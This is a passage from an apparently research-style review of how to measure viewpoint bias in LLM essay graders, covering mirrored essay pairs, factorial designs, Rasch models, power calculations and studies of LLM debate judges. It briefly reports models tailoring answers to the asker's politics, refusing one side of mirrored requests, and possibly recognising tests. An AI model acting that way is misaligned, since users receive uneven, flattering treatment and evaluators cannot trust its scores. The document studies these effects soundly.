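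Hagendorff mainly argues that training models to be helpful, harmless and honest necessarily makes them lean left. Hagendorff says that liberals put avoiding harm and treating people fairly first, while conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which the training largely leaves out. On this view, calling the lean a bias amounts to objecting to the training's goals. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) gives some support to the claim that training contributes to the lean. It found that models without this later training also gave mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, but their skew was generally milder.

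The argument is weakest on questions where both sides appeal to harm or fairness. Opponents of abortion want to prevent harm to the fetus, and supporters of abortion rights want to prevent harm to women, so an instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle the matter. Hagendorff also relies heavily on average differences between liberal and conservative people and governments, which are weak evidence of who is right on a particular policy.

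Critics who call the lean a bias can point to questions that neither facts nor a general duty to avoid harm can settle. Most of Fulay and colleagues' reward models preferred left-wing statements after training on basic facts, and it is hard to see how school science could justify a view on labour unions. Neither defence easily explains why models adapt to the asker, since the facts and the principles of ethics don't change when a Republican asks. But critics have difficulty saying what a neutral model would look like. Aldahoul and colleagues note that political scientists avoid the term "political bias" because neutrality has no clear definition.

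Grading avoids much of this dispute because it has a usable standard of neutrality, equal marks for equally good reasoning and writing. Even if Hagendorff is right that a well-trained model should have progressive views, it doesn't follow that the model should mark a conservative essay down. A teacher who is right about the voting age should still give a top mark to the best essay on the other side.

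### What better reasoning would fix

Strict belief bias is the mechanism most likely to fade as models improve. It was small in the strongest models that Poddar and colleagues tested, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it in weaker ones. *DERELAB* (2026) found a related problem, confirmation bias, when models had to revise a conclusion after contrary evidence. The bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, but Qwen3-32B's extended thinking mode suppressed it. A capable model could still be biased if a school's software asks for a score without letting it reason first.

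Reasoning doesn't seem to stop a model from adapting to the person who asks. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, changed their answers the most for the Republican asker. They stayed closer to Democrats' answers on only 14% to 15% of the questions.

A model's preferences about values could also persist as its reasoning improves, because they are not mistakes in logic. The model could follow an essay's argument perfectly, reject a premise about values, and conclude that the essay lacks support. Better reasoning would prevent this only if the model judged premises by whether a reasonable person could hold them.

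A model's skill at reasoning could make its biased grades harder to recognise. Almost every student essay has real weaknesses, and a stronger model can find more of them. If it searches more thoroughly in essays whose viewpoint it is biased against, every criticism it writes may be correct, but those essays will still get lower marks than equally flawed essays on the other side.

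## How can viewpoint bias in scoring be measured?

To measure viewpoint bias, researchers need a model's scores for essays that argue opposite sides equally well. They can write such essays themselves, or collect real ones and adjust for differences in quality. A model's political opinions don't show whether its scoring is biased, and neither does its agreement with human markers.

### Mirrored pairs

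A mirrored pair is two texts made as alike as possible in structure, length and reasoning that argue for opposite positions. A test with mirrored pairs has four steps:

1. Write an essay in favour of votes at 16, then rewrite it to oppose them, changing only what the new side requires.
2. Have people check that the two essays are equally good.
3. Send each essay to the LLM grader in a separate chat, with the same rubric and request.
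4. Subtract the opposing essay's score from the supporting essay's, and average the differences over many pairs and topics.

The two essays in a pair have to be graded in separate chats because Kay and colleagues found that earlier essays can affect later marks. A model that sees both essays might also recognise the test.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) used opposing texts to study LLM judges on questions without a consensus. One copy of a model wrote an answer of up to 100 words for each side, and another copy critiqued the answers to make sure neither conceded to the other side. The judge scored the answers one at a time and also compared them directly, in three rounds. The researchers then replaced the answers with single words such as "Agree" and "Disagree", which is a useful control because a one-word answer contains no reasoning to reward. However, a model might favor the word "Agree"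 whatever the question, so the question should also be asked with the opposite wording.

Any rewrite changes some words, so even a fair grader will give the two versions in a pair slightly different scores. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tested how seven models analyse international conflicts, dealt with this by adding control pairs. Its 5,600 pairs of prompts described legally equivalent actions by different countries, some in real conflicts and others, used as controls, fictional or uncontested. The differences within the control pairs show how much a model's answers vary when no real dispute is involved. For essay grading, the control pairs could be essays on whether a school should start a chess club or a drama club.

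Part of the uneven treatment in *Poli-Bias* came from models refusing one version of a request and answering the other. An essay test should therefore count refusals for each side. If a grader declines to score some of the essays against abortion, dropping those pairs would hide the clearest cases of unequal treatment. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) measured models' own opinions, and it modelled whether a model answered separately from which way its answer leaned.

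### Crossing position with reasoning quality

A grader that gives every essay 4 out of 6 will pass any test made only of mirrored pairs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge's verdict should stay the same after an irrelevant edit and change after a relevant one. They asked seven models whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. When the cut-off for a verdict was set so that irrelevant edits rarely changed it, the verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of those edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that affected whether the claim was justified.

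A factorial design tests both conditions by varying position and reasoning quality together. For each topic, researchers write four essays, a sound and a flawed one for each side. The flaw has to be the same on both sides, such as a reason that has nothing to do with the conclusion. They then fit this model to the scores:

score = mean + *a*(quality) + *b*(position) + *c*(quality × position) + topic + error

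Quality is +½ for a sound essay and −½ for a flawed one. Position is +½ for side A and −½ for side B. With this coding, *a* is the average gap between sound and flawed essays, and *b* is the average gap between the sides. The interaction, *c*, is the position gap among sound essays minus the position gap among flawed ones. The topic term allows for some questions getting higher scores than others, and the error term covers everything else.

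Here is an invented example, with average scores out of 10. Side A supports votes at 16 and side B opposes them.

| | Side A | Side B | Gap between sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 8.0 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| Flawed reasoning | 6.5 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Cost of the flaw | 1.5 | 2.3 | |

The position effect is the average of the two gaps between sides, (0.6 + 1.4) / 2 = 1.0. The quality effect is the average cost of the flaw, (1.5 + 2.3) / 2 = 1.9. The interaction has a size of 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. (In the formula *c* is −0.8, because the gap is smaller among sound essays.)

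The interaction means that a flaw lowers an essay's score more when the essay argues for the disfavoured side. The same irrelevant reason lowers the score by 1.5 points if the essay supports votes at 16 and by 2.3 points if it opposes them. Researchers who used only sound essays would report a gap of 0.6 points and miss the much larger gap among weaker essays, which many students write.

If statistical software codes the categories as 0 and 1 instead of −½ and +½, *b* becomes the gap at one level of quality, so the same data can give a "position effect" of 0.6 or 1.4. A report should therefore include all four averages.

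An interaction can have more than one cause. The grader may look harder for faults in essays it disagrees with. In the example, it also separates sound from flawed essays less sharply on the side it favours. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) makes a similar distinction using signal detection theory, which separates a judge's leniency from its ability to tell good answers from bad. The scale could also cause the interaction. If the grader almost never gives more than 8, the favoured side's best essays have no room to score higher, and the gap between the two sides' best essays shrinks. Using sound essays that are good but unpolished would help to rule this out.

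The position effect may also differ between topics, and opposite biases can cancel out in the average. Researchers should therefore estimate the gap for each topic and report how widely the gaps vary.

### Real essays with human scores as a control

Essays written for an experiment may not resemble students' work. The alternative is to take real essays that people have already scored, have coders record which side each one takes without seeing its score, and send the essays to the LLM grader. Researchers then fit a regression:

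LLM score = mean + *h*(human score) + *b*(position) + topic + error

Here *b* is the gap in the grader's scores between essays on opposite sides that human raters scored equally. The slope *h* allows for a grader that compresses its scores towards the middle. If the grader shrinks every difference by a third, *h* will be about 0.67, and the shrinkage will not be mistaken for a preference for the side with weaker essays.

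Noise in the human scores can also make an accurate grader look biased. If supporters of votes at 16 wrote essays that were truly one point better on average, a perfect LLM grader would score them one point higher. But if only 70% of the variation in human scores within each side reflects real quality and the rest is noise, the regression will adjust for only 0.7 points of that difference, and the remaining 0.3 will appear as bias towards supporters. Two independent human scores for each essay let researchers estimate the noise and correct for it.

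The method cannot detect a bias that the human raters and the LLM grader share, even with more scoring, so it mainly tests whether the model is more or less biased than the people who supplied the control.

An IBM collection described in *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) would suit this design. It contains 30,497 arguments written by crowd workers on 71 disputed propositions, with each argument labelled for side and quality. Because these are single arguments, a result might not hold for whole essays. The quality labels may also reflect the raters' own preferences.

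Coding an essay's position can be difficult. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, had 22 models place 23,228 arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* on a scale from left to right. People and models agreed only moderately on whether an argument was political (0.578, where 1 is perfect agreement). When people judged which of two arguments was further right, the resulting ranking agreed much better with the best model's ranking (0.86). Whether an essay supports votes at 16 should usually be easier to code than its place on a left–right scale, but some students hedge or change sides halfway. Coding mistakes shrink the measured bias. If coders put 10% of the essays on each side in the wrong group, and the groups are equal in size, a true gap of 1 point will be measured as 0.8 points.

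Testing companies already collect data that could support this kind of study. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 human raters gave to student responses in an American school testing programme. Experts had already scored these responses, and the programme mixed the responses into the raters' ordinary work to check accuracy. The statistical model separated the effects of the response, the question, the rater and the rater's team. Raters differed fairly little in accuracy, but some responses were much harder to score than others.

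That study measured the absolute distance between a rater's score and the experts' score. This suits a study of accuracy but would miss viewpoint bias, because a rater who gives one side a point too many and the other a point too few is off by one point on both. To detect viewpoint bias, researchers would have to record whether each score was too high or too low and which position the essay took.

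### Rasch models and differential functioning

A point may be worth more in one part of a scale than in another, since moving from 5 to 6 is often harder than moving from 3 to 4. Many-facet Rasch models allow for this by working with the odds that a grader gives one score instead of the score just below it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used them to study how nine LLMs rated the hatefulness of social media comments. For essays, the same model would be

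log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

where *P*ₖ is the chance that the grader gives score *k*. The essay's quality is *θ*, the difficulty of the rubric criterion is *δ*, and the grader's severity is *α*. The last term, *τ*ₖ, is how hard it is to reach score *k* from the score below. Higher quality raises the odds of the higher score, and everything else lowers them.

This basic model assumes that a grader is equally severe with everyone. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that this may be unrealistic when raters are biased for or against particular subjects. An analysis of differential rater functioning drops the assumption by adding a term *β* for each combination of grader and group:

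log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ − *β*

Sachdeva and Boudol's study grouped comments by which of 14 identities they targeted. Of the 126 combinations of model and identity, 82 had a *β* significantly different from zero. All nine models, for example, were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than the models' general severity predicted.

To measure viewpoint bias, researchers would replace the identities with positions. Suppose a grader's *β* is 0 for essays that support voting at 16 and 0.4 for essays that oppose it. An opposing essay's odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores are then exp(−0.4), or 0.67, times those of an equally good supporting essay. If the supporting essay had a 50% chance of getting a 5 rather than a 4, the opposing essay would have a 40% chance.

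The statistical model can't detect a bias that every grader shares unless it has other information about quality. If ten LLM graders all mark opposing essays down by the same amount, the model will estimate a lower *θ* for those essays, as if they were worse. Simpler statistics have the same problem. Sunkavalli estimated that 14.3% of the variance in scores for Brazilian essays came from particular models favouring particular essays, and 56.7% from differences between essays on the same prompt. One model's viewpoint bias would be part of the 14.3%, but a bias common to all twelve models would be counted in the 56.7%, where it couldn't be distinguished from differences in quality.

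Sachdeva and Boudol fixed *θ* with human ratings, so their *β* measures how far a model departs from human raters, who have biases of their own. Mirrored pairs work better for essays, because researchers can require both essays in a pair to have the same *θ*. The accuracy of the *β* estimate then depends on how well the two essays are matched.

Researchers also need to check that a Rasch model fits the data. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted separate models to human and LLM ratings of summaries, then checked the size of the prediction errors and whether raters had used all five score categories. In Sunkavalli's audit, the language models' scores for different criteria were more alike than the Rasch model assumes, so Sunkavalli repeated the main comparisons with plain averages. An analysis of viewpoint bias should also compare plain averages, since teachers can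 understand a gap in points more easily than a *β*.

### How many pairs a test needs

The number of mirrored pairs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting, *g*, and on how much the differences within pairs vary. If those differences have a standard deviation *s*, then

number of pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *g*²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the gap if it exists. To detect a 0.3-point gap when paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, researchers need (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 0.3² = 196 pairs. Detecting a 0.1-point gap would take nine times as many, or 1,764.

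Pairing reduces the number of essays researchers need. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for comparing two models on the same questions, because hard questions tend to lower both models' scores. Similarly, two mirrored essays on a dull topic may both score badly. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.5 within pairs, the differences will also have a standard deviation of 1.5. Researchers would then need 392 essays in 196 pairs, rather than 784 unrelated essays, to detect the same gap.

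Detecting an interaction takes much more data than detecting a position effect of the same size. In the factorial design, 98 sets of four essays give the same 196 pairs and are enough to detect a position effect of 0.3. An interaction is the difference between two noisy gaps, so detecting one of 0.3 takes about 392 sets. Many studies large enough to find a position effect will therefore be too small to show whether flaws lower one side's scores more than the other's.

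Repeated scores of the same essay should not be counted as new observations. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated answers from one model are not like answers from different people, and that treating them as if they were makes confidence intervals too narrow. Repetition reduces only the randomness in the model's scoring and does not reduce the differences between one pair of essays and the next.

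In the example above, the variance of the paired differences is 2.25 (1.5²). Suppose 1.75 of this comes from real differences between pairs and 0.50 from the model's randomness. If a researcher has 20 pairs and scores every essay ten times, the random part falls to 0.05 and the standard error of the average gap is √(1.80 / 20) = 0.30 points. Treating the results as 200 independent pairs would give √(2.25 / 200) = 0.11, and the researcher could easily mistake noise for bias. Even unlimited rescoring would reduce the number of pairs needed only from 196 to about 152.

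Pairs on the same topic are also partly repetitions of one another. If a grader dislikes the case against votes at 16, it will probably mark down all 28 opposing essays on that topic. The usual correction, called the design effect, is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of pairs per topic and *ρ* is how strongly the gaps on one topic resemble each other. With 196 pairs on seven topics and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 3.7, so the test is about as informative as one with 53 independent pairs. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, reports design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. It had 468 pairs of results, but they came from only 36 tasks, and its authors write that its power rested on those 36. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large.

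Writing a few pairs on each of many topics is usually better than writing many pairs on a few. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how generalized linear mixed models can estimate how much of the variation in results comes from each source, such as the difficulty of individual questions. NIST, the US standards institute that published the paper, explains that the right method depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Bias on 20 particular essay prompts is easier to estimate than bias on essay prompts in general, but a school that changes its prompts every year needs to know the general bias.

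When a study's design is too complicated for a formula, researchers can simulate data with a known bias and count how often their analysis detects it, as *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) recommends for audits that query one model repeatedly. They still need a realistic estimate of how much scores vary. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that models' answers vary less than people's, so a standard calculation can make a tiny sample look sufficient. It advises counting independent units, such as distinct prompts, instead of individual responses.

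Testing many models and topics creates false alarms. If an audit tests 12 fair graders on 20 topics at the 5% level, about 12 of the 240 tests will be significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, adjusts for every comparison made, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

### Why no significant gap does not mean equality

Suppose a company tests its grader on 50 mirrored pairs and finds a gap of 0.2 points in favour of one side. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.6. The gap is not significant, but the company can't conclude that its grader is unbiased, because the data are also consistent with a bias of half a point. A smaller test would have been even less likely to find a significant gap, so treating a non-significant result as proof of no bias rewards companies for testing less.

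In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the gap in scores between viewpoints is large enough to matter, and researchers need evidence to reject it. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, which is the largest gap they would accept as unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests to show that the gap is below the margin's upper limit and above its lower limit. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

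With 196 pairs and a standard deviation of 1.5, the 90% interval extends about 0.18 points either side of the measured gap. For a margin of 0.3, the possible results include these:

| Measured gap | 90% interval | Within ±0.3? | Significantly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.13 to 0.23 | Yes | No |
| 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.38 | No | No |
| 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.58 | No | Yes |

The middle row shows neither bias nor equality, and the only honest conclusion is that the test was too small. (Its 90% interval excludes zero, but the usual significance test uses the 95% interval, which just includes it.)

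Sunkavalli's audit tested whether updating a model left its agreement with human scores unchanged, within a margin of 0.02 in kappa. For the update from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, the interval for the change in kappa ran from −0.013 to +0.030. The audit did not show a change, because the interval included zero, or equivalence, because it extended past 0.02.

The margin matters more than any other choice in the test, because almost any grader will pass if the margin is large enough. With a margin of 0.3 points, the test needs about 214 pairs to give an unbiased grader an 80% chance of passing. ETS's limit for differences between groups was 0.10 standard deviations, or 0.15 points if scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. Using that limit as the margin would raise the number of pairs needed to about 857. If the exam has a pass mark, it would also make sense to calculate how many students a gap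 as large as the margin would cause to fail.

### When the two essays are not equal

Evidence is the hardest part of a mirrored pair to match. An essay in favour of votes at 16 can mention that Austria adopted them in 2007, but that fact has no exact opposite. The writer of the opposing essay has to leave it out or use a different fact, and either choice may make one essay stronger than the other.

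Invented evidence can be exactly symmetrical. One essay might cite a survey in which 58% of 16-year-olds could name their member of parliament, and the other a survey in which 58% could not. But a grader may rate one figure as more plausible and score the essays accordingly. Background knowledge can justify that difference, and when it does, calling the difference viewpoint bias would be a mistake. Setting the evidence in an imaginary country avoids this problem, but it makes the essays less realistic and may make the model more likely to identify the task as a test. Running the test with both real and imaginary countries would show whether the result depends on the setting.

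Many researchers have language models write the test essays, which is fast but adds another source of unfairness. A model that leans left may write a better case for the left's position, and a fair grader would then give that essay a higher score. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of judges that can use tools, also lists LLM judges' preference for their own outputs as a known bias. Chen and colleagues therefore used three different families of models to write the edits, verify them and judge the results. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because different models may still share a political lean.

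Even careful matching can leave clues in the text. Chen and colleagues found that simple rules based only on surface features could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets for judges. In one set, the designers had tried to stop judges from rewarding length by ensuring the better answer was never the longer one. The shorter answer was then correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge could do well by preferring short answers. Before testing a grader, researchers can check whether length, paragraph count or vocabulary predicts which side an essay takes.

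The grading prompt can also affect the result. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shifted when researchers changed the order of the rubric, the labels for the scores or the reference answer. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, asking the rating questions in reverse order cut the odds of a higher rating from GPT-OSS 120B by nearly half. Such an effect cancels out if it lowers both halves of a mirrored pair equally, but a rubric that stresses "evidence" might help the side with more statistics. Researchers should repeat the test with several reasonable prompts and report how much the gap changes. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* also recommends giving the grader a full-mark reference answer where one is available, but this would be risky on a disputed question because the answer probably takes a side.

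Miller advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, just to reduce noise, because that can change what the test measures. For example, a grader might give one essay a 4 in 60% of attempts and a 5 in the rest, and give its mirror image a 5 in 60% and a 4 in the rest. The true gap between their average scores is 0.2 points. At a temperature of zero, the grader would always give each essay its more likely score, and the measured gap would be 1 point.

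If the grader compares two essays directly, their order can affect the verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges it tested, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Each pair should therefore appear in both orders. Adding more models as judges helps less than their number suggests, because they often make the same mistakes.

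### Noisy text and apparent bias

Spelling mistakes can make a fair text look biased to an LLM judge. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models 3,822 short passages about two people, each with a question that might invite a stereotype, such as which of two tired workers lacked stamina. The models had to decide whether each passage pointed to the first person, the second or neither. The researchers then repeated the test after adding typos or slang to the passages or removing punctuation.

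The errors mostly changed the models' verdicts from "neither" to a choice of one person. With typos in about 30% of words, Llama 3.1 8B changed 240 of its neutral verdicts (about 11%) to a choice, and changed only two choices to neutral. Qwen3 8B changed 112 verdicts from neutral to a choice and 20 from a choice to neutral. For GPT-5.4, the numbers were nearly equal, at 30 and 24.

The passages came from only 42 questions, each repeated with different names, so Ryu and colleagues also counted the results by question. With typos, slang and missing punctuation combined, Llama's answers changed mainly towards naming someone in 41 of the 42 questions, and the other was a tie, so a few odd questions can't explain the result. The researchers did not have people confirm that the noisy passages kept their meaning, or check whether the models chose the person the stereotype would suggest. Their study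 shows that noise makes some models name someone where they had named no one, which is a narrower finding than the word "bias" implies.

The models in this experiment classified text rather than graded it, so the result doesn't show that typos cause viewpoint bias in scores. This finding matters most for researchers who use a model to code real essays by position. A model easily misled by typos could label a balanced but badly spelled essay as taking a side. If human raters also gave such essays low scores, the group for that side would contain more weak essays. Typos could also mislead a model that searches a grader's comments for signs of political bias, although such comments usually contain few.

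For the coding step, researchers could correct the spelling first, or have people code a sample of the essays with the most errors. For the grading step, the two essays in a mirrored pair should contain the same kinds and number of mistakes. Grading each pair both with and without mistakes would also be worthwhile, because classroom essays rarely have perfect prose and *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* found that both models it tested took points off for grammar errors.

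### Checking the pairs with human ratings

A mirrored pair is useful only if its two essays are equally good, so people should rate the essays before the LLM grader does. Each rater should see only one essay from a pair, because someone who reads both may guess the purpose and give them matching scores. Raters should judge the quality of the writing and whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. They should also rate how plausible the evidence is, because the swap is most likely to change that.

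Raters have their own opinions, so half of them should support the position and half should oppose it, to let their leanings roughly cancel out. Comparing the two groups' ratings also shows which pairs they disagree on most.

*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) shows why such checks are worthwhile. The study used pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity, and human graders judged that 91% of the pairs should get the same answer. For the other 9%, a different answer might have been medically appropriate. The graders also differed significantly in how often they saw bias in the models' answers, so one grader's judgement would not have been enough. Chen and colleagues set a minimum level of agreement among their human annotators before running the experiment.

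The ratings also need an equivalence test, because with 20 raters the two sides' essays may differ by half a point even when the difference is not statistically significant. Researchers can rewrite or drop badly matched pairs, but they must do so before seeing the LLM scores, or they might remove the pairs that give unwelcome results.

Small differences will remain, but the analysis can adjust for them. If human raters score the supporting essays 0.2 points higher on average and the LLM grader scores them 1.0 point higher, the best estimate of the grader's bias is about 0.8, provided that both use the scale in the same way. The margin of error must then include the uncertainty in the human ratings. In the factorial design, raters should also confirm that the flaw weakens both sides' essays equally. Otherwise, an interaction might only mean that the writer made one side's mistake worse.

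## Do language-model judges favour some positions over others?

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which is to have an LLM grade pairs of essays that argue opposite positions but are otherwise closely matched. Thirteen searches of arXiv, where most research on language models first appears, and one search of the wider web found no such experiment. The searches did not cover PubMed or news reports, so they could have missed a study in a medical education journal, for example. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* has the closest design, but it changed the phrasing of essays and kept their positions the same.

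The related evidence comes from tasks in which language models judge debates, rate single arguments, rate their agreement with a statement, or place a text on a political scale. Only some of these tasks resemble grading.

### Debate judges

*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, as debate judges. Each model read a case for each side and picked a winner. After the researchers removed the effects of the sides' order and labels, GPT-3.5 still favoured the Pro side and GPT-4 the Con side.

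A judge that leans towards Pro or Con would favour opposite political positions depending on how the motion is worded. For example, Con defends the current law in most countries if the motion is "The voting age should be 16", but wants to change it if the motion is "The voting age should stay at 18". Researchers therefore need to test both wordings to distinguish a preference for one side of the debate from a preference for a political position.

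In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of AI models judged 60 debates between other models. The Opposition won 43 of them (71.7%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points), although the researchers had tried to choose balanced topics. Chance is an unlikely explanation, and the researchers call the result unexplained. They had no human verdicts to compare it with, and the motions may have been easier to attack than to defend.

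*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) looked at which answer won instead of which role. Four models debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the winners. In one format, Haiku judged each question 24 times, and the debaters swapped places so that every model argued both sides. It chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average. If that figure is the share of verdicts won by the more successful side, a judge tossing a coin would reach about 58%, because one side usually gets ahead by luck. In two other formats the figures were 77.7% and 85.9%.

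Carro and colleagues suspect that Haiku's own beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts. That is plausible, but they did not measure those beliefs, and some of the dilemmas had one answer that was much easier to defend, which a fair judge would also keep choosing. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* provides somewhat stronger evidence because it recorded each judge's initial stance. The judges mostly kept that stance, whichever models were debating.

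Even so, the judge in these debates has to choose the right answer, not mark how well each side argued, so it has no way to record that the side it ruled against argued better.

### Scores for the arguments themselves

Carro and colleagues also collected quality judgements, which gave the opposite result. They first established each model's beliefs by asking every question five times, and dropped any question on which rewording changed a model's answer. For each remaining question, they took a debater's arguments for the position it believed in and the same debater's arguments against that position. GPT-5-chat then compared the arguments in pairs without knowing which debater had written them or what that debater believed.

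For all four debaters, GPT-5-chat rated arguments as clearer and more relevant when they went against the debater's own beliefs. It also tended to find that these arguments cited more evidence. In the debates, however, the debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed.

GPT-5-chat preferred arguments that went against the debaters' own beliefs, which seems to conflict with the simple theory that models reward whatever they agree with. It probably shared many of those beliefs, since models from different companies hold many of the same opinions, but nobody measured its opinions on these questions. The arguments may also have differed in quality. Carro and colleagues note that people who lie often tell longer and more elaborate stories, and a model arguing against its beliefs might likewise add more detail. If so, GPT-5-chat was only rewarding better arguments. The contrast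 with the debates is also hard to interpret because a different model judged them.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, compared models' ratings of arguments with the models' own opinions. They repeated four political psychology experiments on ten models. In two of the experiments, the models read arguments for and against policies such as oil drilling or tax cuts, rated each argument's strength from 1 to 7, and reported how much they supported the policy. Each experiment had many versions, with different arguments and different information about the political parties' positions.

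Across those versions, people's support for a policy closely followed the gap between their ratings of the arguments for and against it, with rank correlations of 0.79 in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. For the models that answered often enough to analyse, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 and from 0.19 to 0.66, respectively.

The correlation can't show that models separate the strength of an argument from their own opinion better than people do, because it doesn't show whether the rating or the opinion came first. Someone who reads a strong argument for oil drilling may rate it highly and then support drilling, as a reasonable person should. A low correlation might only mean that a model's ratings and opinions are inconsistent, which is how Pate and colleagues read it. A better test would record each model's opinion before it saw any arguments.

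Many of the models also declined to answer. Only three of the ten gave enough responses in all four experiments. How often a model declined depended on the information in the prompt, so the missing answers may have skewed the results.

### Common and unusual arguments

The closest thing to a direct test concerns how common an argument is. For *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 short essays people had written for 195 debates in the New York Times, and had five language models write essays on the same questions. For each debate, they identified which essays shared a main argument and which made one that nobody else had made. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, for instance, two of the nine human writers argued for keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing sterility, while only one wrote that purification rituals are a search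 for the sacred.

Six automatic evaluators then scored the essays. One was an LLM judge that rated argument quality on the 15 dimensions of Wachsmuth's taxonomy, so its score is closer to a grade than any measure in the debate studies. It favoured the shared arguments over the unique ones in 62.0% of debates when people wrote the essays and in 63.7% when models wrote them. Two reward models favoured the shared arguments in 66% to 75% of debates.

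The result suggests unfairness but does not prove it, since a common argument may be common because it is good. The essays also differed in many ways besides their main argument, although the preference remained when the evaluators saw only a statement of that argument. Kim and colleagues say they did not set out to measure whether distinctive arguments are better or worse.

If a judge's preference for familiar arguments is a bias, it could affect one side more than the other. Suppose most students who support votes at 16 use the familiar argument about taxation without representation, while opponents give a variety of reasons. A judge that favours familiar arguments would then give supporters higher scores, even if it had no bias for or against lowering the voting age. It would also score opponents who use conventional arguments above those who use original ones, and comparing supporters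 with opponents would not detect this.

Kim and colleagues also compared 550 pairs of essays in which a person and a model had made the same main argument. The argument-quality judge preferred the model's essay in 96.2% of debates, a far larger effect than the one for common arguments. If students on one side of a debate in a real class used AI writing tools more than those on the other, this preference could easily look like viewpoint bias.

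Anyone could use the same data to test properly whether language-model judges favour some positions over others. For the 97 debates on yes-or-no questions, Kim and colleagues had a model label the side each essay took. The test would compare the quality scores of the two sides, and would also need human ratings of the same essays. It would be better to check the labels first, because one of the researchers agreed with the model on only 70% of a sample of 20 essays.

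A model's rating is only a rough measure of argument quality. When Ocampo and colleagues had models rank arguments by comparing them in pairs, the best correlations with human rankings were between 0.33 and 0.48, depending on the type of correlation.

In research assessment, *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) describes a comparison in which ChatGPT-4o mini scored the quality of theoretical biology, such as genetics, relatively higher than that of clinical studies with patients. The human benchmark was the average score of the authors' departments, and ChatGPT saw only titles and abstracts, so the difference may not be bias. Biology papers may just state their originality more openly. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that non-neutral wording in a prompt can shift a model's scores in favour of one research paradigm, meaning a shared set of methods and assumptions.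 The wording of a teacher's rubric could presumably affect essay scores in the same way.

### Agreement with a statement

The largest experiment in this area collected 192,000 ratings, but they measure agreement rather than writing quality. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, including lockdowns, healthcare and the sovereignty of Taiwan. Every model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements, from 0% to 100%, under ten conditions. One condition hid the source, and the others attributed the statement to a person, to someone from France, China or the USA, or to a language model.

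With the source hidden, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater, and mostly around 95%. The main exception was the topic of Taiwan, on which DeepSeek Reasoner's average agreement with Grok 2's statements was only 56%.

Agreement fell when the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell the most overall, by 6.18 points, even though DeepSeek is a Chinese company. On international politics, its agreement fell by 24.43 points and Grok 2's by 14.22. The falls for Mistral (4.51 points) and o3-mini (2.64) were smaller, and Mistral's was not statistically significant. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person.

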